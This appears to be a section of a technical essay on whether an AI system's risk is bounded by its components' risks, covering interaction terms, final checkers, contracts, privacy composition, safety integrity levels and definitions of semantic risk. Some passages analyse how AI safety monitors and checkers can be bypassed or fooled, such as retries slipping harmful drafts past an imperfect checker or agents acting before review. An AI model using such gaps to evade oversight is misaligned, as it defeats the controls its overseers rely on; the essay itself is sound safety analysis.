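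Another approach is to limit the connections. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a related security property, survives composition when there is no feedback. They also gave a method of composition that preserves it when there is feedback. The example has feedback because A and B send messages to each other, as two AI agents do in a conversation.

The problem also affects a security condition that practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that two systems that satisfy this condition can form an insecure system when they run in parallel, even with fair scheduling.

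### Labels that combine by maximum

For information labels, the maximum bound holds by definition if the labels are ranked from lowest to highest and a label's rank is the measure of risk. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives every file or variable a security class, and the classes of the inputs determine the class of any result. If the classes run from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret, the result takes the highest class among its inputs. A report based on one unclassified file and one secret file is therefore secret.

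But such a label reflects where information came from, and a combination can reveal more than any of its sources. Under the US federal regulation *§ 1203.302*, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. The maximum rule would leave the compilation unclassified.

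Denning's model also allows classes that aren't ranked in a single order. If the classes are sets of topics, a file that combines medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}, which ranks above both {medical} and {financial}. However, the model still excludes the problem of compilations, because it assumes that if information of class A and information of class B may each flow to a destination, their combination may too. Denning defends this assumption with a short program that copies the two items to the destination separately and combines them there. The argument is hard to refute, because somebody who legitimately holds both items can combine them regardless of how the combination is labeled.

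For databases, Denning suggests separately controlling names, salaries, and the pairs linking them. This protects the link as long as it can't be inferred from the separate lists. The approach also requires someone to foresee that the link is sensitive, just as Spera's test requires someone to write down the dangerous rule.

### Understandable parts, tools and aligned agents

Some AI alignment researchers extend the point to broader properties, such as being interpretable or being a mere tool. An engineer may understand transistors, processors, compilers and the code that trains a neural network, but still not know what the trained network has learned. So a system can be hard to interpret even if each of its parts is easy to interpret. Similarly, a system built from mere tools can be an agent. Transistors have no goals and make no plans, but any AI agent that has goals and makes plans will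 probably run on them.

It is less clear whether a group of aligned agents is itself aligned. If each agent can predict how its actions will affect the whole group, and the agents coordinate well, they can choose actions that keep the group aligned. This reasoning fails when agents can't predict those effects. People in a large organisation often can't, because nobody understands the work of every department, so the organisation can do things that none of its members would want.

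The transistor argument shows that a system can lack a property that each of its parts has, but its example has billions of very simple parts. It doesn't establish that a system of three models with clear interfaces will lose such a property. The argument is relevant to plans to make AI oversight easier by dividing a task into tiny pieces, because inspecting every logic gate in a computer would reveal almost nothing about whether its software is malicious. Smaller pieces are easier to check, but more of the system's behaviour then depends on how they fit together.

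### Adding an interaction term

One reply to emergent harm is to keep the sum bound and add a term for interactions:

R(system) ≤ R(f₁) + … + R(fₙ) + ε.

For probabilities of harm, this always holds if ε is the chance of harm in a run where no component fails. In the paracetamol example, ε is 1%, and the corrected bound is exact.

*CENTRY* approximates total risk as the sum of three parts, for datasets, hardware and models, but this sum is not a guaranteed bound. Banerjee and Raju include interactions in the figures for these parts and allow for separate interaction terms where appropriate. They note that keeping the three parts within budget guarantees a safe total only if the budget leaves room for any underestimate. If the total budget is 3 and the sum could be too low by 0.5, the three parts together can use only 2.5.

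CENTRY's component figures also divide up the whole system's risk, which its monitor infers from the system's behaviour. This makes them useful for diagnosing a running system, but they don't predict a new system's risk from separate tests of its parts, which is what the sum bound was supposed to do.

The same difficulty applies to ε in general, because component tests provide no information about it. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent runs of the complete system with no emergent harm. Those runs would also measure the system's total risk directly, so the developer would not need a bound.

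Developers would save more work with an interaction term if they could measure it once for each pair of components and reuse the results. But the 18 triples that failed in the harness study had no failing pairs, so all their pairwise terms would have been zero. Fifty components form 1,225 pairs, which might be manageable, but they also form 19,600 triples and even more larger groups.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that a harness with 10 stored items of each of three types (memory, prompts or skills, and tools) has 1,300 possible combinations of items from two or three different types. With 100 of each, it has 1,030,000. To avoid checking them all, their monitor keeps a list of observed and predicted interactions and runs a safety check only when every item in a listed interaction is active. This reduced the 43 pairwise failures to 3 while checking 20% to 34% of the agent's actions. Checking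 every action left 1 failure but added 81 to 140 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 33 seconds for the monitor. Developers can therefore find and block many interactions with a reasonable delay, but they have to do it on the combined system.

### Counting the worst system that a component could join

Another reply redefines the risk of a component f as R*(f), the highest risk of any system that contains f. Every system S then satisfies R(S) ≤ R*(f) for each of its components, because S is one of the systems that contain f. The maximum bound therefore holds for every way of combining components and every kind of harm.

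Under this definition, the system's risk is at most the *smallest* of its components' risks, a sign that the definition has made the claim too easy to satisfy. A pocket calculator program, for example, has an extremely high R* because some system contains it alongside a component that is extremely dangerous by itself. The same is true of any component that can sit unused beside a dangerous one, so practically every component gets the highest possible score, and the bound can't be used to tell a calculator from malware.

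Restricting the definition to a list of approved systems makes the scores more informative. In Spera's example, u₁ has a risk of 0 in every team without u₂ and a risk of 1 in any team with it. A certificate that reads "safe unless combined with u₂" would be useful, but writing it requires analyzing the combinations, and each system added to the list requires another analysis.

Restrictiveness also requires more of a component than good behaviour in isolation, but the requirement concerns only how the component responds to its inputs. A supplier can therefore check it without knowing the other components. System B would fail that check before anyone connected it to A.

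## Conditions under which the worst component does bound the system

The counterexamples so far exploit a few specific gaps between what component tests measure and what harms people. A developer who closes those gaps can prove a bound. Let H be the event that a run of the composed system causes harm, and let Fᵢ be the event that component i breaks its specification in that run. The proof uses four assumptions:

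1. The people who certify the components and the people who judge the system use one definition of harm.
2. The system causes harm only in runs where some component breaks its specification, so H ⊆ F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ. This is the *coverage condition*.
3. Each component's certified figure rᵢ is a valid limit on its in-system failure rate, so P(Fᵢ) ≤ rᵢ for the inputs that the component receives inside the system.
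4. One particular component k fails in every harmful run, so H ⊆ Fₖ.

The first three assumptions give the sum bound:

P(H) ≤ P(F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(Fₙ) ≤ r₁ + … + rₙ.

The first step uses the coverage condition, the second is Boole's inequality, and the third uses the in-system rates. If one component also fails in every harmful run, the maximum bound follows:

P(H) ≤ P(Fₖ) ≤ rₖ ≤ max(r₁, …, rₙ).

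The second proof establishes more than the maximum bound. Anyone who knows which component k is can use rₖ alone as the bound, however high the other components' rates are.

The fourth assumption is sufficient for the maximum bound but not necessary. Suppose two components each fail in 100 of 10,000 runs, never in the same run, and half of each component's failures do no harm. The system then causes harm in 100 runs, or 1%. This equals the larger component risk, although neither component fails in every harmful run. If k is the worst component and rₖ is its exact failure rate, then

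P(H) − rₖ = P(harm while k works) − P(k fails without harm).

The maximum bound therefore holds if and only if harmful runs in which the worst component works are no more common than harmless runs in which it fails. In the example, there are 50 runs of each kind.

A bound that holds only because component failure rates include harmless failures can stop holding when engineers fix those failures. If each component's failure rate falls to 0.5% after the fixes but the system still causes harm in 1% of runs, the system's rate of harm exceeds its worst component's failure rate, although the system is no more dangerous than before.

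### What goes wrong without each assumption

In the earlier example of the pharmacy assistant without its checker, the retriever has a certified risk of 0.5% and the writer 1%. Their failures never coincide, and every failure harms a customer. The maximum bound is 1% and the sum bound is 1.5%.

| Missing assumption | Example | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| One definition of harm | The certificates count only wrong medical facts. The pharmacy also counts answers that reveal another customer's prescriptions, which happens in a further 2% of runs. | 3.5% |
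| Coverage condition | In a further 1% of runs, two correct recommendations add up to an overdose. | 2.5% |
| Valid in-system rates | The writer fails only on questions about children's doses, and on a tenth of those. They make up 10% of its test questions but half of the customers' questions. | 5.5% |
| One component that fails in every harmful run | Nothing else goes wrong. | 1.5% |

The sum bound holds only in the last row. In the other three rows, the certificates omit some of the harm, so no method of combining their figures is reliable.

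Broader specifications could satisfy the coverage condition, but they would move the difficulty to the in-system rates. If every component's specification included "never contribute to harm", emergent harm would be impossible by definition. In the overdose example, the component that recommends the cold remedy would then have broken its specification, but only because another component had recommended tablets. No supplier could measure that failure rate without the rest of the system.

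### Systems with a final checker

Engineers can also build a system so that a run can be harmful only if a particular component fails. One such component is a *final checker*, which must accept every output before the output takes effect. If the pharmacy's checker reviews every answer before a customer sees it, a harmful answer can reach a customer only if the checker wrongly accepts it.

Priami's GenOS contains a precise version of this argument for AI coding pipelines. A checker is *sound* if it accepts only programs that satisfy their specification. A pipeline is *guarded* if it can commit a program (put it into use) only after the checker has accepted it. Theorem 4 states that a guarded pipeline with a sound checker commits only programs that satisfy their specification, whatever the generator produces and however the pipeline repairs rejected drafts. The proof uses only the last step,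 because a commit requires acceptance, and acceptance by a sound checker implies that the program satisfies its specification.

Priami notes that tools that produce proofs can be sound, while tests and learned judges usually justify only a probabilistic version of soundness. For that weaker case, Theorem 9 shows that if the checker wrongly accepts a program with probability at most β, the pipeline commits an unsafe program with probability at most β. This is an instance of the fourth assumption, with the checker as component k and β as its risk.

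But β has to hold for what the upstream components actually produce. Suppose the writer drafts a harmful answer in 2% of runs and the checker misses a quarter of those. Then β, the share of runs in which the checker wrongly accepts a draft, is 0.5%. If the pharmacy switches to a cheaper writer that drafts harmful answers in 40% of runs, and the unchanged checker still misses a quarter, β rises to 10%. The checker's old certificate now understates β by a factor of 20.

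A certificate could instead give the miss rate, the share of harmful drafts that the checker accepts. The chance that any single draft is harmful and the checker accepts it can't exceed this rate, so 25% would be a valid limit for both writers if the checker missed 25% of each writer's harmful drafts. That limit is cautious for a writer that seldom errs, but it isn't safe to apply to every writer, because the miss rate can depend on the kind of mistakes a writer makes. The cheaper writer might make more plausible mistakes, and the checker might miss 80% of them. The limit is independent of the writer only if it holds separately for every kind of harmful draft.

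Priami's Theorem 5 covers pipelines that try again after a rejection. If each attempt has at least a probability p of acceptance, given that all earlier attempts were rejected, then the chance that n attempts in a row fail is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This bound holds even if the attempts aren't independent. With a sound checker, retrying can't make the result unsafe, but with an imperfect checker, each retry is another opportunity for a harmful draft to get through.

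Suppose the checker accepts 1% of harmful drafts and 90% of harmless ones, and the pipeline keeps generating independent drafts until the checker accepts one. If half of the drafts are harmful, the final answer is harmful 0.5/(0.5 + 45) ≈ 1.1% of the time. If 99% of the drafts are harmful, the final answer is harmful 0.99/(0.99 + 0.9) ≈ 52% of the time. So β has to be the chance that the checker accepts a harmful draft at any point in the run, rather than the 1% chance for a single draft. An operator can keep β down by limiting the number of retries.

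Theorem 4 also depends on the specification. If the first stage of a coding pipeline turns a request for a sorted copy of a list into a specification that permits overwriting the original, a sound checker can approve a program that meets the specification but destroys the user's data. A pipeline is guarded only if nothing in it can bypass the checker. An agent that can send an email or change a database while it works may cause harm before the checker has anything to examine.

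Finally, safety in this sense doesn't require the system to be useful, since a checker that rejects every draft is sound.

### Worst-case severity

The maximum bound also holds for worst-case severity under a different assumption, which doesn't require any single component to be responsible for all the harm. Let S(ω) be the severity of the harm that the system causes in run ω, and let Sᵢ(ω) be the severity assigned to component i in the same run. Assume that in every run

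S(ω) ≤ max(S₁(ω), …, Sₙ(ω)).

Let Mᵢ be the largest severity that component i reaches in the system. Since Sᵢ(ω) never exceeds Mᵢ, the severity in every run satisfies S(ω) ≤ max(M₁, …, Mₙ). The right-hand side does not depend on the run, so it also bounds the system's worst case. The bound depends only on the values Mᵢ, so it holds even if the worst component differs from run to run.

As in the first pharmacy example, the same assumption doesn't give a maximum bound for probability or expected loss. For any severity level s, a run can exceed s only if some component exceeds s in that run. By Boole's inequality,

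P(S > s) ≤ P(S₁ > s) + … + P(Sₙ > s).

This is a sum bound for every severity level s. When s reaches the largest Mᵢ, every term on the right is zero, so the maximum and the sum are both zero. The worst-case severity result is therefore the zero-risk case of the sum bound.

A system's risk can exceed that of its riskiest component once the component risks are positive, and tests without a severe failure don't justify treating a component's risk as zero.

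Hard limits outside the model can justify this assumption. Suppose ten purchasing agents use bank accounts that reject any payment above £100. If severity means the largest single wrongful payment, the system's worst case is £100, whatever the models do. If severity means the total amount lost, ten wrongful payments of £100 in one run give a severity of £1,000. That is larger than any component's severity, so the assumption is false and the maximum bound fails. Emergent harm makes the assumption false for the same reason.

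(The maximum bound for ultrametrics has a similar proof, with the maximum entering at each stage of a chain instead of in each run.)

### Contracts between components

A final checker can fail, and some systems have no suitable place for one. Software engineers can also combine separate guarantees using *assume-guarantee contracts*. Under such a contract, a component must meet a guarantee about its output whenever an assumption about its inputs is true.

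For the pharmacy, the retriever's contract could guarantee that its passages come from current leaflets and don't contradict each other. The writer's contract would assume such passages and guarantee an answer within the leaflets' dose limits. To connect the two, an engineer has to show that the retriever's guarantee implies the writer's assumption. If every guarantee in a chain implies the next component's assumption and no component breaks its contract, the last guarantee holds for the whole system.

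Contracts can also expose some emergent harms before anyone runs the system, but only if someone has thought to include the relevant assumption. For example, the contract for the component that recommends headache tablets might include the assumption that the customer takes no other product with paracetamol. An engineer who tries to connect this component to the one that recommends cold remedies will then find that nothing guarantees the assumption holds.

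When a guarantee holds only with some probability, the contract must specify which inputs that probability refers to. A *marginal* guarantee is an average over a particular mix of inputs, while a *conditional* guarantee holds in each situation that the earlier components can create. Suppose the writer fails whenever the passages contradict each other, and only then, and that this happens on 1% of its test questions. Its marginal guarantee is a 1% failure rate. If another supplier's retriever returns contradictory passages in 30% of runs, the writer fails in 30% of runs. A conditional guarantee of 1% would have to hold even when the passages conflict, so this writer could not meet it.

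Marginal rates measured inside the finished system are enough for the sum bound, but stronger rules than addition can require conditional guarantees.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives such rules for algorithms that use fallible predictions, for example to decide which files to keep in a computer's fast memory. The usual measure of performance is the *competitive ratio*, which is an algorithm's expected cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. A ratio of 1.5 means the expected cost is 50% above that minimum.

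Their first rule is a maximum bound. Let the system's cost be the sum of the component costs, and let OPTᵢ be the lowest possible cost of component i's task. Suppose that, after every history that the earlier components can produce, component i's expected cost is at most aᵢ × OPTᵢ. Suppose also that the lowest possible cost for the whole system is at least β(OPT₁ + … + OPTₙ) in every run, for some β between 0 and 1. (This β has nothing to do with false acceptance.) For fixed ratios aᵢ, the result is

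system ratio ≤ max(a₁, …, aₙ)/β.

With β = 1, the system's ratio is at most the largest component ratio because, as with a router that ignores the question, it is at most a weighted average of the component ratios. If two components have ratios of 1.2 and 1.5 and ideal costs of 100 and 50, the total cost is at most 120 + 75 = 195, and the system's ratio is at most 195/150 = 1.3. But if a better overall plan could do both jobs for 75, then β = 0.5, the ratio can be as high as 195/75 = 2.6, and the rule gives a limit of 1.5/0.5 = 3.

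Zhao and colleagues warn that marginal bounds on each component are not enough for this rule. Each guarantee must hold after every reachable history, which requires either fresh randomness in each component or a guarantee that covers inputs chosen in response to earlier events. For example, a checker that reads a random half of each answer finds an error in a fixed place half the time. If the writer uses the same random seed, its errors could fall in the unread half every time, and the checker would find none.

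The bound is a product instead of a maximum when each component creates the next one's task and only the last component's cost counts. The last component's ratio rₘ compares its cost with the lowest possible cost of the task it received, but an earlier component may have made that task harder. Let dᵢ be the largest factor by which the lowest possible cost of the task component i creates can exceed that of the task it received. Zhao and colleagues show that the system's expected cost is at most rₘ × d₁ × … × dₘ₋₁ times the lowest possible cost of the first task. If the last ratio is 1.5 and two earlier components can each double the lowest possible cost, the limit is six times the lowest possible cost of the first task.

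Nobody can calculate these factors from the components' own ratios. If a retriever drops the one relevant leaflet, a perfect writer would still score perfectly relative to the passages it received, but the customer would get a poor answer. Their third rule, for errors that pass from one component to the next, is the Lipschitz recursion derived earlier. For a component with several inputs, the rule needs a limit on the component's response to all of them together.

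Zhao and colleagues present these rules as elementary sufficient conditions and don't claim a general theory of composition. They add that a safety monitor can control only costs it can observe and actions the system can still reverse. This limit applies to final checkers.

### The Composition Calculus for safety assertions

Some proposals specify how to combine safety scores before anyone has proved the combination valid. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, 2026) describes a machine-readable "safety assertion" that an engineer can attach to a dataset, a model or a whole system. The assertion records the property claimed, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the test conditions. A set of rules called the Composition Calculus then derives assertions about a system from those about its parts.

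Xiaofei Zhao suggests scoring a voting ensemble by its least robust model, so an ensemble of two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would score 0.6. Robustness here is accuracy under attack, so this is equivalent to bounding the ensemble's failure rate by the highest failure rate among its models. Zhao calls the rule conservative and offers a weighted average as an alternative, but doesn't prove that either is a valid bound.

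The minimum rule is valid if the ensemble fails only when its less robust model fails. Otherwise, the rule can overstate the ensemble's robustness. If the ensemble counts a disagreement as a failure and the models fail on different inputs, the 20% and 40% failure rates add up to 60%, which leaves a robustness of 0.4. A majority vote of three models with a robustness of 0.6 each can also fall to 0.4 if, whenever one model fails, exactly one other fails too.

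Another rule uses a weighted average. A store of 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95 receives 2,000 new ones with an accuracy of 0.80, and the combined score is

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80)/10,000 = 0.92.

This calculation is exact for the store if both scores measure the same thing and the two sets share no documents. It doesn't give the accuracy of the documents retrieved for customers' questions. If half of those documents come from the new set, and the retriever picks at random within each set, their accuracy is 0.875.

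A third rule is a logical AND. In the paper's example, a system counts as "truthful" only if two other assertions pass, one about data accuracy and one about how often the retriever finds the right documents. For pass-or-fail properties, this rule is the maximum bound. But neither assertion concerns the model that writes the answer. Both could still pass if that model misread every passage, so the list of requirements doesn't meet the coverage condition.

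In one case, the calculus requires a new measurement instead of a calculation. A dataset may have a true-or-false assertion that it contains no personal data. For a model trained on that dataset, Xiaofei Zhao replaces this assertion with a score between 0 and 1 for resistance to memorisation, which engineers measure by attacking the model. Similarly, the deployment policy in the paper's illustrative case study requires the running system's error rate to be below 3% and restores the previous version if it exceeds 4%, regardless of the component scores.

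The calculus is thus a way to record and apply composition rules consistently. The designer still chooses the rule, and a designer who chooses the minimum has to show that its premise holds.

### Privacy loss over separate and shared data

Differential privacy is a field with proofs of both a maximum rule and a sum rule, and the difference between them is easy to state. A randomised procedure M, such as a query that adds noise to its answer, is *ε-differentially private* if

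P(M(x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ T)

for every set of answers T and any two datasets x and x′ that differ by the presence of one person's record. The number ε measures privacy loss. With ε = 0.5, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

Suppose a hospital runs two private queries with losses ε₁ and ε₂. Smith (2022) explains that the combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂ under the simplest rule for successive queries on the same data. If the queries cover disjoint parts of the data, the bound is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. With losses of 0.3 and 0.5, the combined loss is at most 0.8 if both queries cover all patients, and at most 0.5 if one covers only children and the other only adults.

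The sum comes from multiplying probabilities. If one person's record can change the probability of the first answer by a factor of e^ε₁ and that of the second by e^ε₂, it can change the probability of the pair by e^(ε₁ + ε₂). With disjoint data, the record affects only one of the queries, so the other factor is 1 and the total change is at most the larger of e^ε₁ and e^ε₂. Each patient's whole loss comes from a single query, as in the fourth assumption of the theorem. That query differs between patients, so the bound that covers everyone is the maximum.

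The benefit of using disjoint data grows with the number of queries. Fifty queries with a privacy loss of 0.1 each have a combined loss of up to 5 on shared data but only 0.1 on disjoint data. Course notes from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, list 0.01 to 1 as the range typically recommended for a good guarantee. The notes also use a theorem on disjoint subsets to show that the noise doesn't always have to grow with the number of queries.

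When parts of a system use the same data, designers have to divide a fixed privacy budget among them. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing money, because a larger share makes one part more accurate but leaves less for the others. Shabadi and Alur's method for AI agents divides a budget of bad runs in much the same way.

The maximum rule also depends on the unit of protection. According to OpenDP's notes, a procedure with loss ε for individuals has loss kε for groups of k people. If a parent's record is in the adult data and a child's is in the other part, the family's records affect both queries, and the family's losses again add up to 0.8. Losses can also add up if neighbouring datasets differ by an *edit* to one record instead of its presence, because editing someone's age could move the record from one part to the other.

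If an AI company assigns each customer to one of several assistants, and each assistant's risk limit holds for every customer it serves, no customer's risk exceeds the largest of those limits. The chance that at least one customer is harmed still grows with the number of customers.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build safety systems for factories and refineries use a rule that looks like the maximum bound. IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that contain electronics, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The testing company Intertek (2026) lists the standard's limits for safety functions that seldom have to act:

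| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 |

The final draft of the standard's second part (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 1999) contains the weakest-link rule. The highest SIL that a subsystem can support depends on its design. A subsystem with poorly defined failure modes and no fault tolerance can support at most SIL 2 if 90% to 99% of its failures are safe or detected, and the standard doesn't allow it if the share is below 60%. When a safety function depends on a single series of subsystems, the lowest of their limits applies to the whole function. In the draft's example, a function that depends on subsystems limited to SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 1 is limited to SIL 1.

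The weakest-link rule limits the safety level that can be claimed for a system, whereas the maximum bound would limit the system's risk. A system of SIL 2 parts can be rated no higher than SIL 2, but the correct rating may be lower. The IEC therefore also requires an estimate of the whole function's failure probability, including which subsystems are in series, where any one failure disables the function.

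Suppose a pressure sensor and a valve each fail with probability 0.006 when needed, which is in the SIL 2 range, and both designs support SIL 2. The weakest-link rule would then permit a SIL 2 claim for the system. But the probabilities add up to 0.012, which is in the SIL 1 range, as is the exact figure of 0.011964 if the failures are independent. The system could reach SIL 2 only if the two parts failed together with a probability above 0.002, meaning that they shared more than a third of their failures. Otherwise the designer needs better parts, for example two with failure probabilities below 0.005.

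For safety functions that act frequently or continuously, the standard sets limits on dangerous failures per hour. In a safety manual, Schneider Electric tells users to add the values along the chain and compare the total with the limit for the required level. If three parts each have 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, each is within the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷, but their total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ meets only SIL 2.

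The weakest-link rule applies in addition to the requirement that failure probabilities meet the target. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, slides for a reliability course, explain that the rule prevents designers from using overly optimistic failure figures to justify a design that is too simple. If the calculation indicates SIL 3 but the design supports only SIL 2, designers can claim only SIL 2. Lundteigen and Rausand also ask what basis the standard has for its limits, and whether such prescriptive rules could give "a false comfort".

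A redundant system can support a higher SIL than its best part. In an example from the IEC draft, one pair of subsystems supports SIL 2 and another supports SIL 1. Either pair can perform the safety function alone, so the system can tolerate a fault in one of them. Under the draft's rule, together they support SIL 3, one level above the better pair. However, another subsystem in series with them supports only SIL 2, which limits the complete system to SIL 2.

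The designer can claim that extra level only if the failure probability also supports it. That probability must include common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts. If two redundant channels each fail with probability 0.006 and share a fifth of their failures, the probability that both fail is at least 0.0012, which is too high for SIL 3 however the designer arranges the channels.

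The second edition (IEC, 2010) and the draft third edition (IEC, 2025) both keep a rule for elements in series. The draft adds requirements for analysing common-cause failures. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

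## What "semantic risk" must specify before a bound can be checked

The failure probabilities behind a safety integrity level are for events an engineer can observe, such as a valve failing to close. The pharmacy assistant, however, can do harm mostly through what its answers mean. The risk of such harm is sometimes called *semantic risk*, but the term has no agreed definition. Hacker News user tonycca, for example, uses it for the probability that an AI system misinterprets something in a way that matters while its output looks right. This definition would include a misread question that hurts nobody but exclude accurate instructions for making a poison. The maximum bound can't be true or false for semantic risk until someone defines what R measures.

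### Six choices behind one number

Anyone who defines R has to make at least six choices. Here is one possible set for the pharmacy assistant:

| Choice | Example | Effect of choosing differently |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Advice that could make a customer ill | Counting leaked prescriptions as well adds failures |
| Inputs | A random sample of last month's conversations | An attacker who picks the questions finds more failures |
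| System boundary | The whole conversation, including any orders placed | Grading each reply separately misses harm that builds up |
| Severity scale | 0 harmless, 1 nuisance, 2 needs a doctor, 3 danger to life | A yes-or-no scale treats a nuisance like a death |
| Judge | Two pharmacists | A language model is cheaper but may miss different errors |
| Rule for combining runs | Share of conversations with grade 2 or 3 | An average or a maximum gives another number |

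The choice of inputs can matter more than the model's behaviour. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common such requests are. In one test, the model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful or toxic requests and 15.2% of sexual ones, a threefold difference. But sexual requests were also about 40 times as common in a collection of real conversations. The estimated exposure is therefore about 9 in 1,000 queries for sexual content and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content, a ratio of about 130. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.)

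The system boundary matters because replies that are acceptable individually can be harmful together. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe although no single exchange crosses the risk threshold. For example, a customer who asks about headache tablets and, five messages later, about a cold remedy may get two correct replies that together lead to an overdose. Yet Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests) and found that 68% use isolated single exchanges and 79% rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

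### An average and a worst case

Let x be what a customer asks, S(x) the record of what the assistant does in response, and h the judge's grade for that record. The record has to include the question, because "Yes, two tablets" can be good advice for one customer and dangerous for another. The average risk is

R(S) = E[h(S(x))],

where E averages over the chosen mix of questions and over the model's own random choices. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) also writes a model's overall risk as an expectation. The worst-case alternative is

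R_worst(S) = max h(S(x)),

where the maximum covers everything that a customer or attacker could ask.

"Semantic risk" could mean any of four numbers calculated from the same data. Suppose pharmacists grade 10,000 conversations for harm and give 200 of them grade 1, 50 grade 2, 10 grade 3 and the rest grade 0. The average grade is (200 × 1 + 50 × 2 + 10 × 3)/10,000 = 0.033, and the worst grade is 3. The share of conversations with any harm is 2.6%, and the share with grade 2 or 3 is 0.6%.

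The strict worst case is 3 for almost any chatbot, so it is more informative to average over the model's random choices for each question and then take the maximum over questions. If the assistant endangers life in one of every 1,000 answers to its worst question and is otherwise harmless, the result is 0.003.

An average per conversation also leaves out how many people use the system. Yu and colleagues tested three chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time. But they estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol as for claude-sonnet-5, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use it.

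### Passages and advice on one scale

These formulas don't yet define a risk for the retriever, because the function h grades advice and the retriever returns passages. Suppose one supplier reports that 4% of its retriever's passages are irrelevant, and another reports that its writer has an average harm of 0.02. Although 0.04 is larger than 0.02, we can't conclude that the retriever is riskier, because the two numbers measure different things.

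A developer could score a retriever by asking a judge to grade the harm to a customer who followed its passages directly. An empty search result would then be graded harmless, even if it leads the writer model to guess. The developer could instead feed the passages to a standard writer model and grade its answers, but the retriever's score would then depend on which writer model was chosen. Grading the harm that the retriever's mistakes cause in the finished assistant avoids both problems, but the retriever's supplier can't do this without the other components.

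*agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, makes the conversion explicit by having the developer declare a function that combines the component losses and the components' shared state into one loss for the system. The paper also proves that, under three conditions, running a component separately reveals how its losses behave in each shared state inside the system. The developer must know how often each state occurs in the system, the component must behave the same way in a given state whether it runs alone or in the system, and the separate runs must cover every state that occurs in the system.

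If a component's tests don't cover every state it encounters in the system, its failure rate there is uncertain by as much as the share of runs with untested states. Suppose the writer's separate tests never included contradictory passages, which it receives in 4% of the assistant's runs. If it fails on other passages in 1% of all runs, its failure rate inside the assistant could be anywhere from 1% to 5%.

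The mismatch disappears when all the parts are of the same kind. *CGRiC* splits a model's response into claims, bounds the risk for each claim and combines the bounds according to which claims depend on which. Each bound concerns the same kind of event, an incorrect claim, so combining them makes sense. However, whether a claim is correct doesn't determine whether it is safe.

Using the same risk formula across domains is not enough to establish a bound. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) calls a framework quantitatively composable if its risk formula and the meanings of its variables stay the same in every domain. Its "composition theorem" establishes that the formula gives a well-defined, non-negative risk for every valid path to failure, but it does not relate that risk to the risks of the components.

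### How a change of scale can reverse the result

Once components and system share a scale, the maximum bound requires only that the scale put risks in the right order. If φ is any strictly increasing rescaling, such as squaring positive numbers, then φ(max(a, b)) = max(φ(a), φ(b)), so a system's risk R is at most max(a, b) exactly when φ(R) is at most max(φ(a), φ(b)). A bound by the sum a + b can hold on one scale and fail after such a rescaling.

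Yu and colleagues rescaled the severity levels in their mental-health benchmark. They took levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 from a clinical assessment tool and, after consulting experts, gave them the values 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose two components have worst-case severities at levels 1 and 2, and the system's is at level 3. The sum bound holds on the original levels, since 1 + 2 = 3, but fails on the new values, since 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 and the system's severity is 1. The maximum bound fails on both scales.

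This protection covers the final risk figures, but not severities that the developer has yet to average. Suppose the retriever returns slightly outdated passages in 7% of runs, which is a level 1 fault. In 5% of runs the fault makes no difference, and in the other 2% it leads the writer to recommend a life-threatening dose, which is level 3. The writer meets its specification in every run. On the original levels, the retriever's average risk is 0.07 and the assistant's is 0.06, so the maximum bound holds. On the new values, the averages are 0.007 and 0.02, so the bound fails. Averages therefore need severities in numerical units, while an ordering is enough for worst-case severity and for value-at-risk, which picks one result from an ordered list.

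Rescaling the components *separately* can also change whether the maximum bound appears to hold. Suppose that on a common scale from 0 to 10, the retriever has a risk of 2, the writer 4 and the assistant 3, so the bound holds. If the writer's supplier certifies the same risk as 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest component risk appears to be the retriever's 2, and the assistant appears to exceed it. If the assistant's risk were 5 instead, it would exceed both components on the common scale, but the bound would appear to hold if the retriever's supplier reported 20 on a scale from 0 to 100.

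Anyone who notices the units can correct such errors. Real tests also differ in what their scores mean. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks. Three give a yes-or-no verdict, one scores from 1 to 5 how far an answer violates a policy, and one gives a score from 0 to 1 that combines refusal, specificity and persuasiveness.

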